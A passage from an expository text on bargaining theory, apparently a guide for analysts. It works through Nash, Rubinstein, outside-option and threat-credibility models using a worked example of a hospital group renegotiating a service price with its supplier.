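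Rubinstein also solved a version in which delay costs each side only a fixed amount per round, such as lawyers' fees. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it takes the entire surplus. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost for one round. Even a small difference in fees can therefore decide which side gets all or nearly all of the surplus. With equal costs, the model has many possible outcomes, some of which include delays. This version is a poor fit for a stoppage at the hospital group, where most of the cost of delay is the lost gain from the service.

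### Delay or collapse

A 1986 article by Binmore and colleagues presents two alternating-offers models, one in which the bargainers are impatient and another in which they fear that the talks will collapse. In both, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the loss from refusing one more offer becomes negligible.

When the parties agree in order to avoid delay, refusing an offer leaves each side with its inside option for another round. The disagreement point is therefore what each side would get if the dispute never ended, which is 20 for the group and 0 for the supplier. At equal weights, the price is 45. The group earns at a rate of 60 a year in the first two weeks of a stoppage, but this hardly matters because the disagreement point depends on what it would earn in a permanent dispute.

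When the risk of collapse drives agreement, the parties don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries some probability q that an outside event will end the talks. If that happens, each side gets its breakdown payoff. Otherwise, the talks go on to the next round. Earnings in the meantime don't affect the split, so the breakdown payoffs are the disagreement point. The probability 1 − q replaces the discount factor. The two sides have equal weights because the same event ends the talks for both, which makes this probability the same for each. If the group would get 40 after a collapse and the supplier would get 0, the surplus is 50 and the price is 35.

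A real dispute usually involves both impatience and a risk of collapse. Let λ be the rate at which the talks collapse, so that a λ of 0.1 a year means that a collapse would come after ten years on average. If both sides discount at the same rate r, each side's disagreement payoff is:

d = (r × inside option + λ × breakdown payoff) / (r + λ)

To see why, suppose the two sides never agree. The group earns its inside option until the collapse and its breakdown payoff every year afterward. At a discount rate of r, the income before the collapse is worth inside option / (r + λ) today, and the income afterward is worth λ × breakdown payoff / (r × (r + λ)). Adding the two and multiplying by r converts the total to a yearly figure, d.

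If r and λ are equal, d is the simple average of the two payoffs. The group's d is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30, which leaves a surplus of 60. The supplier gains half of that surplus, so the price is 40 and the group keeps 60.

When the discount rates differ, each side's d uses its own rate. The result in the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues then implies that the supplier's weight is (rb + λ) / (rb + rs + 2λ). The table shows how the price changes as collapse becomes more likely.

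| Yearly rate of collapse (λ) | Price if both discount at 10% | Price if the group discounts at 15% and the supplier at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 62.5 |
| 5% | 41.7 | 53.3 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 48.8 |
| 30% | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| 100% | 35.9 | 37.5 |

In the last column, a 10% rate of collapse cuts the price by nearly 14 million a year. Part of the fall comes from the group's better fallback, since the group would earn 40 after a collapse and only 20 in a stoppage. The rest comes from the bargaining weights, because the supplier's greater patience counts for less when both sides face the same risk of collapse.

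The analyst has to express the risk of collapse as a rate per year of dispute, like the discount rates. A 5% chance each month amounts to a yearly rate of about 60%, several times a normal discount rate. With both sides discounting at 10%, this risk would raise the group's disagreement payoff to about 37.

A risk of collapse can also hurt the buyer. If a collapse left the group with 10 a year instead of 40, its d with r and λ equal would be 15, and the price would rise to 47.5 because the group would be paying extra to avoid the collapse.

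The right disagreement point depends on what could end the dispute before the parties do. If the regulator is content and the supplier is financially sound, the talks could drag on for a year without collapsing, and the inside options are the right choice. If the supplier is close to bankruptcy or a ruling on the service is due next month, the breakdown payoffs should get most of the weight. The group's decision to leave doesn't count toward λ, because leaving is an outside option.

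### Assumptions and signs that they have failed

Both Nash and Rubinstein assume that each side knows what the other would earn with and without a deal. In Rubinstein's model with discounting, the parties agree on the first offer, so the stoppage that determines the price never happens. A real stoppage is therefore a sign that some assumption has failed. Binmore and colleagues report that most research on why rational bargainers fail to agree has looked at incomplete information about preferences.

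Suppose the supplier doesn't know whether manual work would earn the group 20 a year or 60. With full information and equal weights, the price would be 45 in the first case and 25 in the second. A group that would earn only 20 could get a lower price by claiming 60, so the supplier has good reason to doubt the claim. Sitting out a stoppage is one way to support it. Compared with a deal at 25, each month without the service costs the group 1.25 million if it would really earn 60, but 4.6 million if it would earn 20. Refused offers, slow concessions and actual stoppages all suggest that one side is testing the other's claims in this way.

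The models also assume that the value of a deal is known. But the 100 a year that the group earns with the service is a forecast, and next year's version may be better or worse. If both sides are equally uncertain and neither minds risk, the analyst can use the average forecast. If the uncertainty worries them, they are likely to sign short contracts, link the fee to use, or allow either side to reopen the price. The price in such a contract shouldn't be read as a settled division of the surplus.

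The third assumption is that agreements are enforced. Rubinstein's model ends when a player accepts an offer, but in business a signed contract may not prevent hold-up. In a 1992 article, Rubinstein and Wolinsky studied *renegotiation-proof* contracts, which are roughly those that both parties would never gain by replacing at any stage. A fixed price meets this condition if a new price would only move money from one side to the other. But it protects the group only if a court would enforce the contract quickly enough.

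Where enforcement is weak, the supplier may demand a higher price mid-contract, let the quality of service slip, or raise disputes at the customer's busiest times. The analyst should then recalculate the price at each renewal, using both sides' fallbacks at that date. If manual work would earn the group 20 this year, 10 next year and nothing the year after, the price at equal weights rises from 45 to 50 and then to 55. The increase comes entirely from the group's worsening fallback, since the value of the service and each side's negotiating ability stay the same.

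Rubinstein's model also requires that both sides can make offers. Binmore and colleagues point out that models in which only one side makes offers give all the bargaining power to that side. With the stoppage as its only alternative, the group would then pay up to 80. A supplier with a published price list and no negotiating staff may appear to be in this position, but that depends on whether it could credibly refuse to consider a large customer's counteroffer. A history of discounts to other large customers would suggest that it does negotiate.

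A more technical objection is that people think in round numbers. Binmore and colleagues show that if two equally patient players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and a round of delay costs them less than 1% of the dollar, any division can be an equilibrium. Neither player can hold out for a fraction of a cent more, because offers change only in whole cents. The hospital group and its supplier could easily be in the same position. If both discount at 10% a year and exchange offers every week, a round of delay costs them about 0.2% of the surplus, but a price in whole millions can change only in steps of 1.4% of the surplus.

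Binmore and colleagues judge that people usually notice smaller differences in money than in time, which would preserve Rubinstein's result. If the negotiators do think in whole millions, a custom such as last year's fee plus 3% may settle the price instead. The analyst can check this against past renewals. If the fee rose by the same percentage each year while the buyer's fallback was getting much worse, the parties were probably following custom, and the supplier may have leverage it hasn't used.

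## Deciding whether the buyer's alternative changes the price

The price of 45 was calculated without considering that the hospital group could leave. The best alternative on the market is worth 40 a year to the group. Under the outside-option principle, its managers would not get a discount by pointing to this alternative, because at a price of 45 the group already keeps 55, more than the 40 it would get by leaving.

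### Why a weak alternative changes nothing

*Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Shaked and Sutton, 1984) analyses a firm that bargains with its workers but can switch, with some friction, to unemployed outsiders. Later models simplified the problem by giving a fixed payoff to the side that leaves. Osborne's graduate lecture course *ECO2030* (2018) starts from a single round of this simpler game.

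In a single round, the supplier names a price, and the group accepts, refuses or leaves. A group without an alternative would fall back on manual work, worth 20, so the supplier could charge 80. If the group has an alternative worth 40, the supplier can charge only 60. Any alternative better than manual work lowers the price here, because the group can't make a counteroffer.

When the two sides can keep making offers, the group does better by making a counteroffer than by leaving. Suppose there is 70 to divide and leaving would gain the group 20, both measured relative to a permanent stoppage. With discount factors of 0.9 and no right to leave, the side that proposes keeps 36.8 and the other accepts 33.2. Now suppose the group can leave right after hearing an offer. If it refuses and makes its own proposal a round later, it gets 36.8, which is worth 33.2 today, compared with 20 from leaving.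 The supplier knows that the group would rather stay, so it offers 33.2, just as it would if the group had no alternative.

An alternative worth 65 a year changes the price, because leaving would gain the group 45, more than the 33.2 the supplier would otherwise offer. The supplier therefore has to offer 45. The group can't get more by refusing. If it refused and made its own proposal in the next round, it would have to leave the supplier 22.5, the present value of the 25 that the supplier could get a round later. The group would keep 47.5, which is worth only 42.75 today, so it accepts the 45. The price is 35, which leaves the group exactly as well off as it would be with the alternative.

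Shaked and Sutton's method of bounds shows that no other pattern of offers would give the group more. Let M be the most the group could gain in any equilibrium when it proposes. The supplier never needs to offer more than the larger of 45 and 0.9 × M. If 0.9 × M were larger, the bounds would be the same as in Rubinstein's game without a right to leave, so M would be at most 36.8 and 0.9 × M at most 33.2, which is less than 45. So the supplier never has to offer more than 45, and the group never accepts less.

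When offers follow one another quickly, the result is a simple rule:

buyer's payoff = the larger of (inside option + (1 − w) × surplus) and the outside option

With equal bargaining weights, the hospital group gets 55 or its outside option, whichever is larger. Barth (1991), in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, quotes John Sutton's 1986 remark that the threat to use a weaker option is "empty".

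The rule also covers unequal weights. In Watson's version, chance decides who proposes in each round, and a side's weight is its probability of proposing. If the supplier proposes three-quarters of the time, the group can expect to gain only 17.5 by continuing to bargain. It would gain 20 by leaving for the alternative worth 40, so its threat to leave is now credible and the supplier has to match the alternative.

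### The two rules compared

The table sets the outside-option principle beside split-the-difference. The group's payoff is in brackets after each price.

| Group's outside option | Supplier's weight | Price under the outside-option principle | Price under split-the-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 45 (55) | 45 (55) |
| 40 | 0.50 | 45 (55) | 35 (65) |
| 55 | 0.50 | 45 (55) | 27.5 (72.5) |
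| 65 | 0.50 | 35 (65) | 22.5 (77.5) |
| 40 | 0.75 | 60 (40) | 47.5 (52.5) |
| 65 | 0.75 | 35 (65) | 28.75 (71.25) |

With a supplier weight of 0.75, the alternative worth 40 raises the group's payoff from 37.5 to 40. A credible threat to leave therefore limits how much the supplier can take, but the group still earns 10 less than it did before it adopted the service.

Under the outside-option principle, an alternative worth 65 gives a price of 35 at either bargaining weight. Once the group can credibly leave, the supplier's patience or negotiating skill no longer affects the price.

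The rules also differ in how much the group saves when its alternative improves. With equal weights, splitting the difference saves the group half a million for every extra million that the alternative is worth. Under the outside-option principle, the group saves nothing more as the alternative improves from 20 to 55 million, and then saves a full million for each million after that. Splitting the difference is at least as favourable to the group for any alternative worth between 20 and 90 million, so an analyst who applies it wrongly will promise the group a larger discount than it will get.

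An analyst using the outside-option principle doesn't always need a precise estimate of the alternative. If reasonable assumptions about switching time put the alternative between 28 and 45, the price at equal weights is 45 across that range. At a supplier weight of 0.75, the price falls from 62.5 to 55 over the same range, so a better estimate would be useful.

### How to classify a real alternative

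Before choosing a rule, the analyst has to classify the alternative by how the group would come to use it.

| How the group would come to use an alternative worth 40 | Type of fallback | Price at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| During the dispute, with the supplier still available afterwards | Inside option | 35 |
| By choosing to leave for good | Outside option | 45 |
| After an accidental collapse, where fear of collapse is what makes the parties settle | Breakdown payoff | 35 |

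Osborne explains that any refusal of an offer might cause talks to break down, so a higher payoff from breakdown makes refusing more attractive, even if that payoff is worse than the deal.

Whether an alternative is an inside or an outside option depends on its details. If a rival rents out its service by the month and the group can cancel at any time, the rental is an inside option. If the group must first spend 80 on retraining and sign a five-year contract, the alternative is an outside option, because the group could hardly go back to its old supplier a month later.

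The same rival can provide both a complete replacement and temporary cover during a stoppage. Suppose the group could rent the rival's service for a few wards during a stoppage, raising the group's earnings during that time from 20 to 30. The price would then fall from 45 to 40, even if a complete switch were still worth only 40 to the group and still had no effect on the price.

If the group's own board set the deadline and could extend it when it arrived, leaving at that point would still be a choice, not an accident.

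### Fallbacks that change during the dispute

A weak outside option can affect the agreed price if the inside option runs out. Barth models a union that receives strike pay for a limited time. The workers could take jobs elsewhere that pay less than they would win if strike pay lasted forever, but more than they would win without it. Both sides know from the start that the workers would leave once strike pay ended. The agreed wage is a weighted average of the outside wage and the wage the union would win with unlimited strike pay.

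For the hospital group, suppose manual work earns 20 a year for six months and then nothing, because the staff are exhausted. If both sides discount at 10% and the group has no useful alternative, it keeps about 45.5. With an alternative worth 50, Barth's formula gives:

(1 − e^(−0.1 × 0.5)) × 55 + e^(−0.1 × 0.5) × 50 = 50.2

The alternative cuts the price from 54.5 to 49.8. An analyst who assumed that manual work could go on forever would have put the group's payoff at 55 and concluded that the alternative was too weak to change the price.

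An alternative that doesn't exist yet can also lower today's price. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998), a survey of these models, describes one by Rubio in which the value of leaving changes over time. The option affects the outcome if it is worth more than the ordinary bargaining payoff in at least one period when its holder could use it. Suppose that in a year a rival will launch a service worth 65 to the group. The group could refuse every offer until then, so at a discount rate of 10% it can obtain about 64 now, at a price of 36. This holds only if the group could get through a year of manual work.

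In a 1997 model by Compte and Jehiel, which Cunyat also describes, each offer improves the other side's outside option. The parties therefore begin with offers they don't mean seriously and settle only after a delay. If they would lose very little by leaving, they may leave at once. A supplier could face this problem if its customer would show a written discount to a rival and ask for a better offer.

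### Who can leave, and when

In the game that leads to the outside-option principle, the group can leave only after hearing an offer. The other side therefore always has a last chance to save the deal, which Binmore and colleagues consider the essence of face-to-face bargaining. They contrast this game with Avner Shaked's model of markets where traders make binding deals quickly by telephone. In that model, a player can make an offer, hear it refused and hang up.

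A buyer that can leave when the supplier rejects its offer can present that offer as final. A supplier that believes this will accept almost any price above its cost. Whether the buyer would leave depends on what it expects from staying. In one of Shaked's equilibria, a buyer that stays after its final offer is rejected gets its worst terms from then on. Those terms are worth no more to it than leaving, so its threat to leave is credible. In another equilibrium, nobody expects the buyer to leave, and it has no reason to.

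Cunyat gives the thresholds for the case in which only one player can leave, and only after its own offer has been rejected. When offers follow one another quickly, an alternative worth 40 still has no effect on the hospital group's price at equal weights. With an alternative worth 65, any price between the supplier's cost of 10 and 35 can be an equilibrium.

The principle fails completely if either side can leave after any refusal. Ponsatí and Sákovics (1998), in *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, show that bargaining then has a continuum of equilibria, some with long delays, even if both sides would get nothing by leaving. Each proposer can threaten to leave but expects to be weak in the next round, when the other side will be making the threats. In the hospital example, with the alternative worth 40 and quick offers, Cunyat's formula allows any price between 10 and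 60, which is every price at which neither side would rather leave.

*Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* and Shaked's examples show that small differences in the bargaining rules can greatly change the outcome. In *Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining*, De Magistris warns that conclusions about alternatives and bargaining power drawn under one set of rules may not hold under another.

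The face-to-face version seems to fit the hospital group better. A switch takes six months, and the supplier would probably hear about it before the group had committed itself, and could then make a better offer. The telephone version fits better where a buyer can sign a binding contract with a rival the same afternoon.

Watson identifies another exception, which arises when leaving the talks barely reduces the parties' combined payoff. In his example, an inventor has created a product worth 10 to a manufacturer, whose contract pays the inventor 9 if it launches the product. The manufacturer can launch at any time, which would end the talks and leave it with 1. Under the outside-option principle, it could stall until the inventor accepted 5. But there is also an equilibrium in which both expect the manufacturer to launch as soon as an offer is rejected, and the inventor keeps the 9.

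This could protect the inventor from hold-up. It doesn't help predict the hospital group's price, because if the group left, the two sides' combined payoff would fall from 90 to 40.

### A buyer with two possible suppliers

So far the alternative has had a fixed value, but a rival supplier also has a price to negotiate. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with one item and two possible buyers, who value it at h and l, where h is larger. In each round, the seller chooses whom to talk to, and chance decides which of the two makes an offer. If everyone is patient and behaves in the same way regardless of which talks have already failed, the seller deals with the high-value buyer at a price of:

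max(h/2, l)

The same calculation works for a buyer with two suppliers. Here h, the total gain from a deal with the present supplier, is 70, and l is the total gain from a deal with the rival, including the rival's profit. If l is 20, the group gains 35 and pays its present supplier 45. If l is 50, the group gains 50 and pays 30.

The rival's profit belongs in l because a rival that expects to lose the contract would cut its price almost to cost. An analyst who values the alternative at the rival's first quote will undervalue it. If the quote includes a profit of 10 a year, the hospital group's alternative is worth up to 49 a year instead of 40, after allowing for the six months before the switch is complete. At equal weights, even 49 is too little to affect the price.

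When players' behaviour can depend on past talks, subgame-perfect equilibrium no longer gives a single price. Abreu and Manea show that the seller can get any price from h/2 to h. The hospital group could therefore gain anywhere from 35, at a price of 45, to 70, at a price of 10. Having a second supplier never makes the group worse off than having only one, but it may not help at all.

The group gains nothing from a strong rival supplier if, whenever talks with one supplier fail, the group almost always returns to that same supplier. Neither supplier then has much reason to undercut the other, because each expects to win the contract once the group has begun talks with it. The group can end up with a gain of 35 even though the rival could have offered 50.

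The group can also do better than max(h/2, l). Suppose that if the present supplier refuses an offer, the group will spend several rounds in talks with the rival that both expect to be fruitless before returning. The present supplier accepts a low price to avoid this delay. With three such rounds and quick offers, the group gains four-fifths of the 70, or 56, and pays 24. It would carry out the threat because both sides believe that returning early would bring it only the ordinary gain of 50.

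Abreu and Manea propose two restrictions that together bring back the single price. First, a failed negotiation with a supplier must not greatly increase that supplier's chance of eventually winning the contract relative to its rival's. This rules out the extreme loyalty that weakens competition. Second, the group must not enter talks hoping that they will fail, which rules out the staged talks with the rival. Abreu and Manea consider both plausible but leave researchers to judge whether each fits a particular case.

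The assumption that a buyer's loyalty to one supplier is limited is doubtful for some large organisations. A public body may name a preferred bidder and negotiate with it alone for months, even after several disappointing offers. If the suppliers know this, having a rival available may do little to lower the price. An analyst can check what the organisation did in earlier purchases when talks with its preferred bidder went badly.

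The restriction on staged talks is less convincing while the old contract is still running than during a stoppage, when every week without the service costs the group money. While the contract runs, managers can meet a rival mainly to worry their present supplier, although the supplier may have seen this before and ignore it.

The hospital group also needs to be free to turn to the rival as soon as an offer fails. Abreu and Manea cite an earlier model in which whoever refuses an offer must make the next one. In that model, the high-value partner can hold up a deal with the rival, and the seller gets no more than h/2 from that partner, however good the rival is. A clause giving the present supplier a period of exclusive talks could have a similar effect on the group.

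### Uncertainty about the alternative

The hospital group may not know what the alternative is worth. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 65 or 15 a year, an average of 40. If the group can find out only by switching, and it doesn't mind the risk, it should value the alternative at 40. At equal weights, the threat to leave is then empty and the price stays at 45.

The alternative matters more if a trial on one ward would reveal its value to both sides before the group had to decide. A good result would lower the price to 35 and a bad one would leave it at 45, so a deal signed shortly before the result would be priced at about 40. The trial is therefore worth roughly 5 million a year to the group, even though the alternative is, on average, too weak to affect the price.

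The outcome can also depend on when the parties learn what their outside options are worth. Cunyat describes a 1996 model by Ponsatí and Sákovics in which they learn this partway through the talks. Depending on how far off that date is, the outcome may be inefficient, or the parties may take their outside options before they know the value.

A buyer may also be unsure whether it will be able to leave when it wants to. *Randomly available outside options in bargaining* (Ponsati and Sákovics, 2001) models players who know what leaving is worth, but whose chances to leave come up at random after refusals. If the outside options have intermediate values, there are again many equilibria, some with delay. If they are very valuable, the players may delay a deal in the hope of getting a chance to leave.

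It is even harder to tell whether the alternative changes the price if the group knows what its alternative is worth and the supplier doesn't. Suppose the supplier must either insist on a price of 45 or settle for 35. A group with an alternative worth 40 would accept either price, but a group with one worth 65 would accept only 35. Settling for 35 guarantees the supplier a profit of 25. Insisting on 45 earns it a profit of 35 if the group's alternative is worth 40 and nothing if it is worth 65.

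The supplier should concede a price of 35 if it puts the chance of a strong alternative above 2/7, or about 29%. Customers with a weak alternative then also pay 35, because the supplier can't tell them from customers with a strong one. If the supplier thinks the chance is only 20%, it will insist on 45 and lose every customer whose alternative is strong. With full information, it would have kept those customers by matching their alternative.

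An outside option can hurt the side that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the item. Buyers who value it little can show this by responding slowly, since they lose less by waiting. If the seller can stop the talks and sell on the open market, slow responses become a less useful signal. Buyers who value the item highly then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

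A supplier with other hospitals waiting for its service could have the same problem. It would be less exposed if it had another way to learn what each customer's alternative was worth, such as a ward trial or a rival's signed quote. A customer with a strong alternative would have good reason to show the supplier that evidence.

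## Judging whether a threat to withhold supply is credible

The price of 45 is based on the assumption that the service stops while the hospital group and its supplier are in dispute, but nothing forces the supplier to stop it. If the old contract set a price of 30 and the supplier keeps working on those terms, the group meanwhile earns 70 a year and the supplier earns 20. Those earnings already add up to 90, so a new deal would create no surplus, and the price stays at 30. The extra 15 million a year depends on the supplier's threat to stop work, so an analyst has to judge whether the supplier would carry it out.

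### Choosing threats before the talks

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), each side first binds itself to what it will do if there is no deal. The two sides then bargain, with the payoffs from those plans as their disagreement point.

In the bargaining stage, both sides state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise both carry out their threats. Many pairs of demands are equilibria, because a supplier that is sure the group will pay exactly 25 can do no better than ask for 25. Nash narrowed them down by assuming both sides are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Asking for a little more then brings a small gain but also a small risk of losing the whole deal. The side that gains more from the deal has more to lose, so it moderates its demand. As the uncertainty shrinks, the outcome approaches Nash's earlier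 solution.

Suppose the supplier can threaten either to stop the service or to keep it running at 30, and the group can either stay quiet or warn other hospitals about the supplier. Warnings cost the group 2 a year in staff time and legal advice. They cost the supplier 12 a year in lost customers if it has cut off a hospital, and 4 if it hasn't. Each cell gives the group's earnings without a deal, then the supplier's, then the price they would agree on at equal weights.

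| | Group stays quiet | Group warns other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier keeps the service running | 70 and 20, price 30 | 68 and 16, price 29 |
| Supplier stops the service | 20 and 0, price 45 | 18 and −12, price 40 |

Whatever the other side does, the supplier can raise the price by threatening to stop supplying, and the group can lower it by threatening to warn others. Both therefore make their threats, and they sign at a price of 40. Neither carries its threat out. If they did, they would together earn only 6 a year instead of 90.

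At equal weights, a threat pays if it would cost the other side more than its maker. Stopping the service would cost the group 50 and the supplier 20, and half the difference is the 15 by which the price rises. With unequal weights, the price formula implies that the supplier's threat pays if:

w × buyer's loss > (1 − w) × supplier's loss

Here the supplier is better off threatening to stop only if its weight, w, is above 2/7, or about 0.29. With a weight of 0.2, it would gain 14 from a deal made under that threat, less than the 20 it earns by carrying on.

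In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics object to treating threats and bargaining weights separately. They describe two siblings dividing ten euros. A court fight would waste seven euros and leave two for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. Nash's solution adds half of the seven to each of these amounts, giving 5.5 and 4.5. But the siblings could fight over the seven too, and the one with the better lawyer would again get more. Repeating this reasoning gives a two-to-one split of the whole ten euros. The argument suits disputes in which the parties could keep fighting over whatever remains unsettled, such as lawsuits.

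Threats work in Nash's bargaining model because the parties can't back out of them. A threat to withhold supply is less credible when the supplier can reconsider it every week, because stopping supply costs the supplier money.

### When the supplier decides week by week

Haller and Holden's *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining* (1990) and Fernandez and Glazer's *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (1991) model strikes without binding threats. In both, a union and a firm exchange offers as in Rubinstein's model. After each refusal, the union decides whether to strike for that period or keep working at the old wage. The hospital's supplier likewise chooses between stopping for a week and continuing to work at 30.

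In one equilibrium, the supplier never stops working and the price stays at 30. A week's stoppage would cost the supplier about 0.4 million, and the group wouldn't pay more afterwards because it expects the supplier to keep working.

In another, the supplier stops after every refusal, and the price is the full alternating-offers split of 45 million a year. The supplier is willing to stop because both sides expect that if it ever kept supplying after a refusal, the group would never believe the threat again and would pay only 30 million a year. Stopping for a week loses the supplier 0.4 million, which is far less than the 15 million a year it would lose if the group no longer believed the threat.

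The supplier may be able to get even more. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) generalise both strike models and show that a side's earnings after a refusal affect the terms only in rounds when that side is responding to an offer. The supplier therefore weakens its position if it stops work after turning down the group's offer. If it stops only after the group has refused, its own fallback is 20 instead of 0, while the group's is still 20. With frequent offers, the price is then 10 + 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 55. The group keeps 45, which is still more than the 40 it would get by leaving.

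So any price from 30 to 55 is possible, depending on what the two sides expect of each other. An analyst who reports 45 without evidence about those expectations is being too precise.

The same range of outcomes makes stoppages possible even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose both sides expect a six-month stoppage followed by a deal at 45. Both would be better off signing at 45 on the first day. But if the group tries to settle early, both will expect a price of 55 from then on, and if the supplier resumes work early, both will expect 30. At a discount rate of 10%, the stoppage and the later deal are together worth about 33 a year to the supplier and 53 to the group. The supplier would get only 20 a year if it gave way early, and the group would get only 45 if it did. Each therefore prefers to wait, even though the stoppage destroys 35 million.

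This shows that a long stoppage can happen even when both sides have full information, though it doesn't show that one is likely. Rusinowska and Ozkardas (2015) find that such strikes can happen only if the wage under the old contract is low enough. A supplier that already charges 45 gains nothing by stopping after every refusal, because that strategy also leads to a price of 45. *Determinants of US Labor Disputes* reports that American unions' choice between striking and continuing to work responds to economic and policy changes that make one threat more attractive than the other.

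### Commitment and stubbornness

A side that can't rely on expectations may try to bind itself. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to give up one's own freedom of choice. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but makes an enforceable bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. A seller who knows this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

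She could also pay the other party to the bet a small sum to cancel it. Schelling thinks most commitments have weaknesses like this, and that the ability to commit depends on laws, institutions and who the parties are.

A supplier could bind itself through its other contracts. Suppose it has promised ten other hospitals any discount that it gives this group. Cutting the price by 5 would then cost it 55 in total (5 here and 50 elsewhere), more than the 35 it would lose if the group left. The promise makes its refusal to cut the price believable, as long as the group knows about the promise and the other hospitals would find out about a discount.

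The group can do the same, for instance by having its board publicly forbid any increase. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post, each signing a binding final offer before receiving the other's. If the offers are incompatible, they make no sale, even though both wanted one.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford modelled the risk that both sides commit and reach an impasse. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes a simple version in which each side's attempt to commit succeeds with probability q. If trying has little downside, both sides try, and an impasse occurs with probability q².

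Suppose q is one half in the hospital case. If only the supplier succeeds, the group pays 60, the most it will pay before leaving. If only the group succeeds, it pays 10, the supplier's cost. If neither succeeds, they settle at 45, and if both do, the group leaves. The supplier's expected profit is about 21 a year if both try and 17.5 if only the group does, so it tries, even though it would make 35 if neither did. The group also does better by trying, whatever the supplier does. When both try, there is a 25% chance that the group leaves, which would make the two sides jointly 50 a year worse off than a deal.

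Firmer commitments don't always make an impasse more likely. In Crawford's original model, the sides make their demands before they know how costly it will be to back down. Dutta, who extends the model, explains that there are typically equilibria without disagreement if the cost will probably be high, but that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement if the cost will very probably be low. A side that expects its opponent to stand firm has good reason to make a demand compatible with the opponent's.

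A side may also gain by pretending to be inflexible. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul assume that each side has a small chance of being truly inflexible. Flexible bargainers imitate inflexible ones, and each waits for the other to give in. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems to be inflexible.

In one example, a contract at 45 is due for renewal. The supplier insists on 55 and the group on 45, so each would gain 10 a year by winning. If the service stops, the supplier loses 35 a year by waiting instead of accepting 45, while the group loses only 25 by waiting instead of paying 55. Because the supplier loses more, it will keep waiting only if the group is more likely to give in each week than the supplier is. Each week that the group holds out therefore adds more to its reputation for stubbornness than the same week adds to the supplier's. The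 supplier can keep up only if it sometimes gives in at the very start, because holding out is then stronger evidence that it is inflexible. If each side has a 10% chance of being inflexible and both discount at the same rate, the supplier gives in at once with a probability of about 48%.

### A checklist for the analyst

To judge a threat to withhold supply, an analyst can ask:

1. What does withholding cost the supplier per week?
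2. Can the supplier withhold only part of the service?
3. Can the buyer observe the withholding and verify that it is deliberate?
4. Can supply restart quickly after a deal?
5. Which side runs out of reserves first?

These questions assume that the supplier is able to stop, which is less clear when the supplier is an AI system.

In the renewal dispute, the supplier loses its margin of 35 million a year during a stoppage, or about 0.67 million a week. The loss rises to 0.77 million a week if the supplier must keep paying 5 million a year in salaries and leases. It would be smaller if the supplier could use its idle capacity elsewhere, just as strikers lose less if they can find other work. In *Unions Bargaining and Strikes*, Cramton and Tracy assume that such workers receive the nonunion wage during a strike.

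The group's manual work earns money at an annual rate of 60 for the first two weeks, 30 from then until week 10, and 10 after that, compared with 55 under the old contract.

| Length of stoppage | Group's total loss | Supplier's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −0.2 (a gain) | 1.3 |
| 10 weeks | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 26 weeks | 17.5 | 17.5 |

A two-week stoppage would leave the group slightly better off, because it would pay no fee while its pharmacists covered the work. The threat is therefore worth little unless the supplier can hold out for months. If the supplier won the extra 10 a year, it would need eight months to recover the cost of a ten-week stoppage and 21 months for a half-year one.

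If cutting off a hospital also cost the supplier 6 million a year in business from other hospitals, as in the earlier estimate, winning would be worth only 4 million a year. The supplier would need more than four years to recover the cost of a half-year stoppage, so with a three-year contract, its threat to hold out that long isn't credible. A ten-week stoppage could still pay for itself in 20 months if it worked. But giving in would cost the group 30 million over the contract, so it would do better to wait out the stoppage and lose 3.7 million.

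The supplier's reputation could also make the threat more credible. If its other customers are about to renew and would pay more after seeing it withhold supply, the supplier may gain more than it loses by carrying out the threat. The analyst needs to know how many of those contracts expire soon, and whether those customers would be more likely to accept a higher price or to look for a new supplier.

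A threat to withhold part of the supply is easier to believe than a threat to withhold all of it. Schelling observes that a donor's threat to end all foreign aid may not be taken seriously because carrying it out would hurt both sides too much, whereas a threat to make a small cut each time funds are misused is believable. If the supplier shut down one of ten equal wards, it would lose only about 0.07 million a week and show that it was prepared to go further. But a partial shutdown would also give the group time to practise manual work on that ward or begin its six-month switch.

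The buyer has to know that the supplier is withholding on purpose. If the service slows down, the buyer may suspect a technical fault and see no reason to pay more. Schelling describes a similar problem with American aid to Europe in 1950. The agency in charge announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it hadn't set the base figures, so the plan wasn't convincing, because nobody could have checked whether the agency had made the adjustments.

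A slow restart makes stopping more expensive for the supplier. If reconnecting the wards took two months, the supplier would lose another 5.8 million in margin after the group had given in. If it could not restore the service at all, it would have nothing left to sell once it carried out the threat.

Both sides can build up reserves before the contract expires. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* gives the examples of a firm that stockpiles a 30-day inventory or plans to hire replacement workers, and a union that arranges strike benefits. The hospital group can't stockpile bed assignments, but it can book agency pharmacists in advance. If they kept its manual earnings at 30 through week 26, its half-year loss would fall from 17.5 to 11.3 million, not counting the agency's fees. Without them, its overtime runs out around week 10, and from then on it loses more each week than the supplier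 does. A supplier without the cash to last ten weeks would never reach that point.

### Threats of harm beyond refusal

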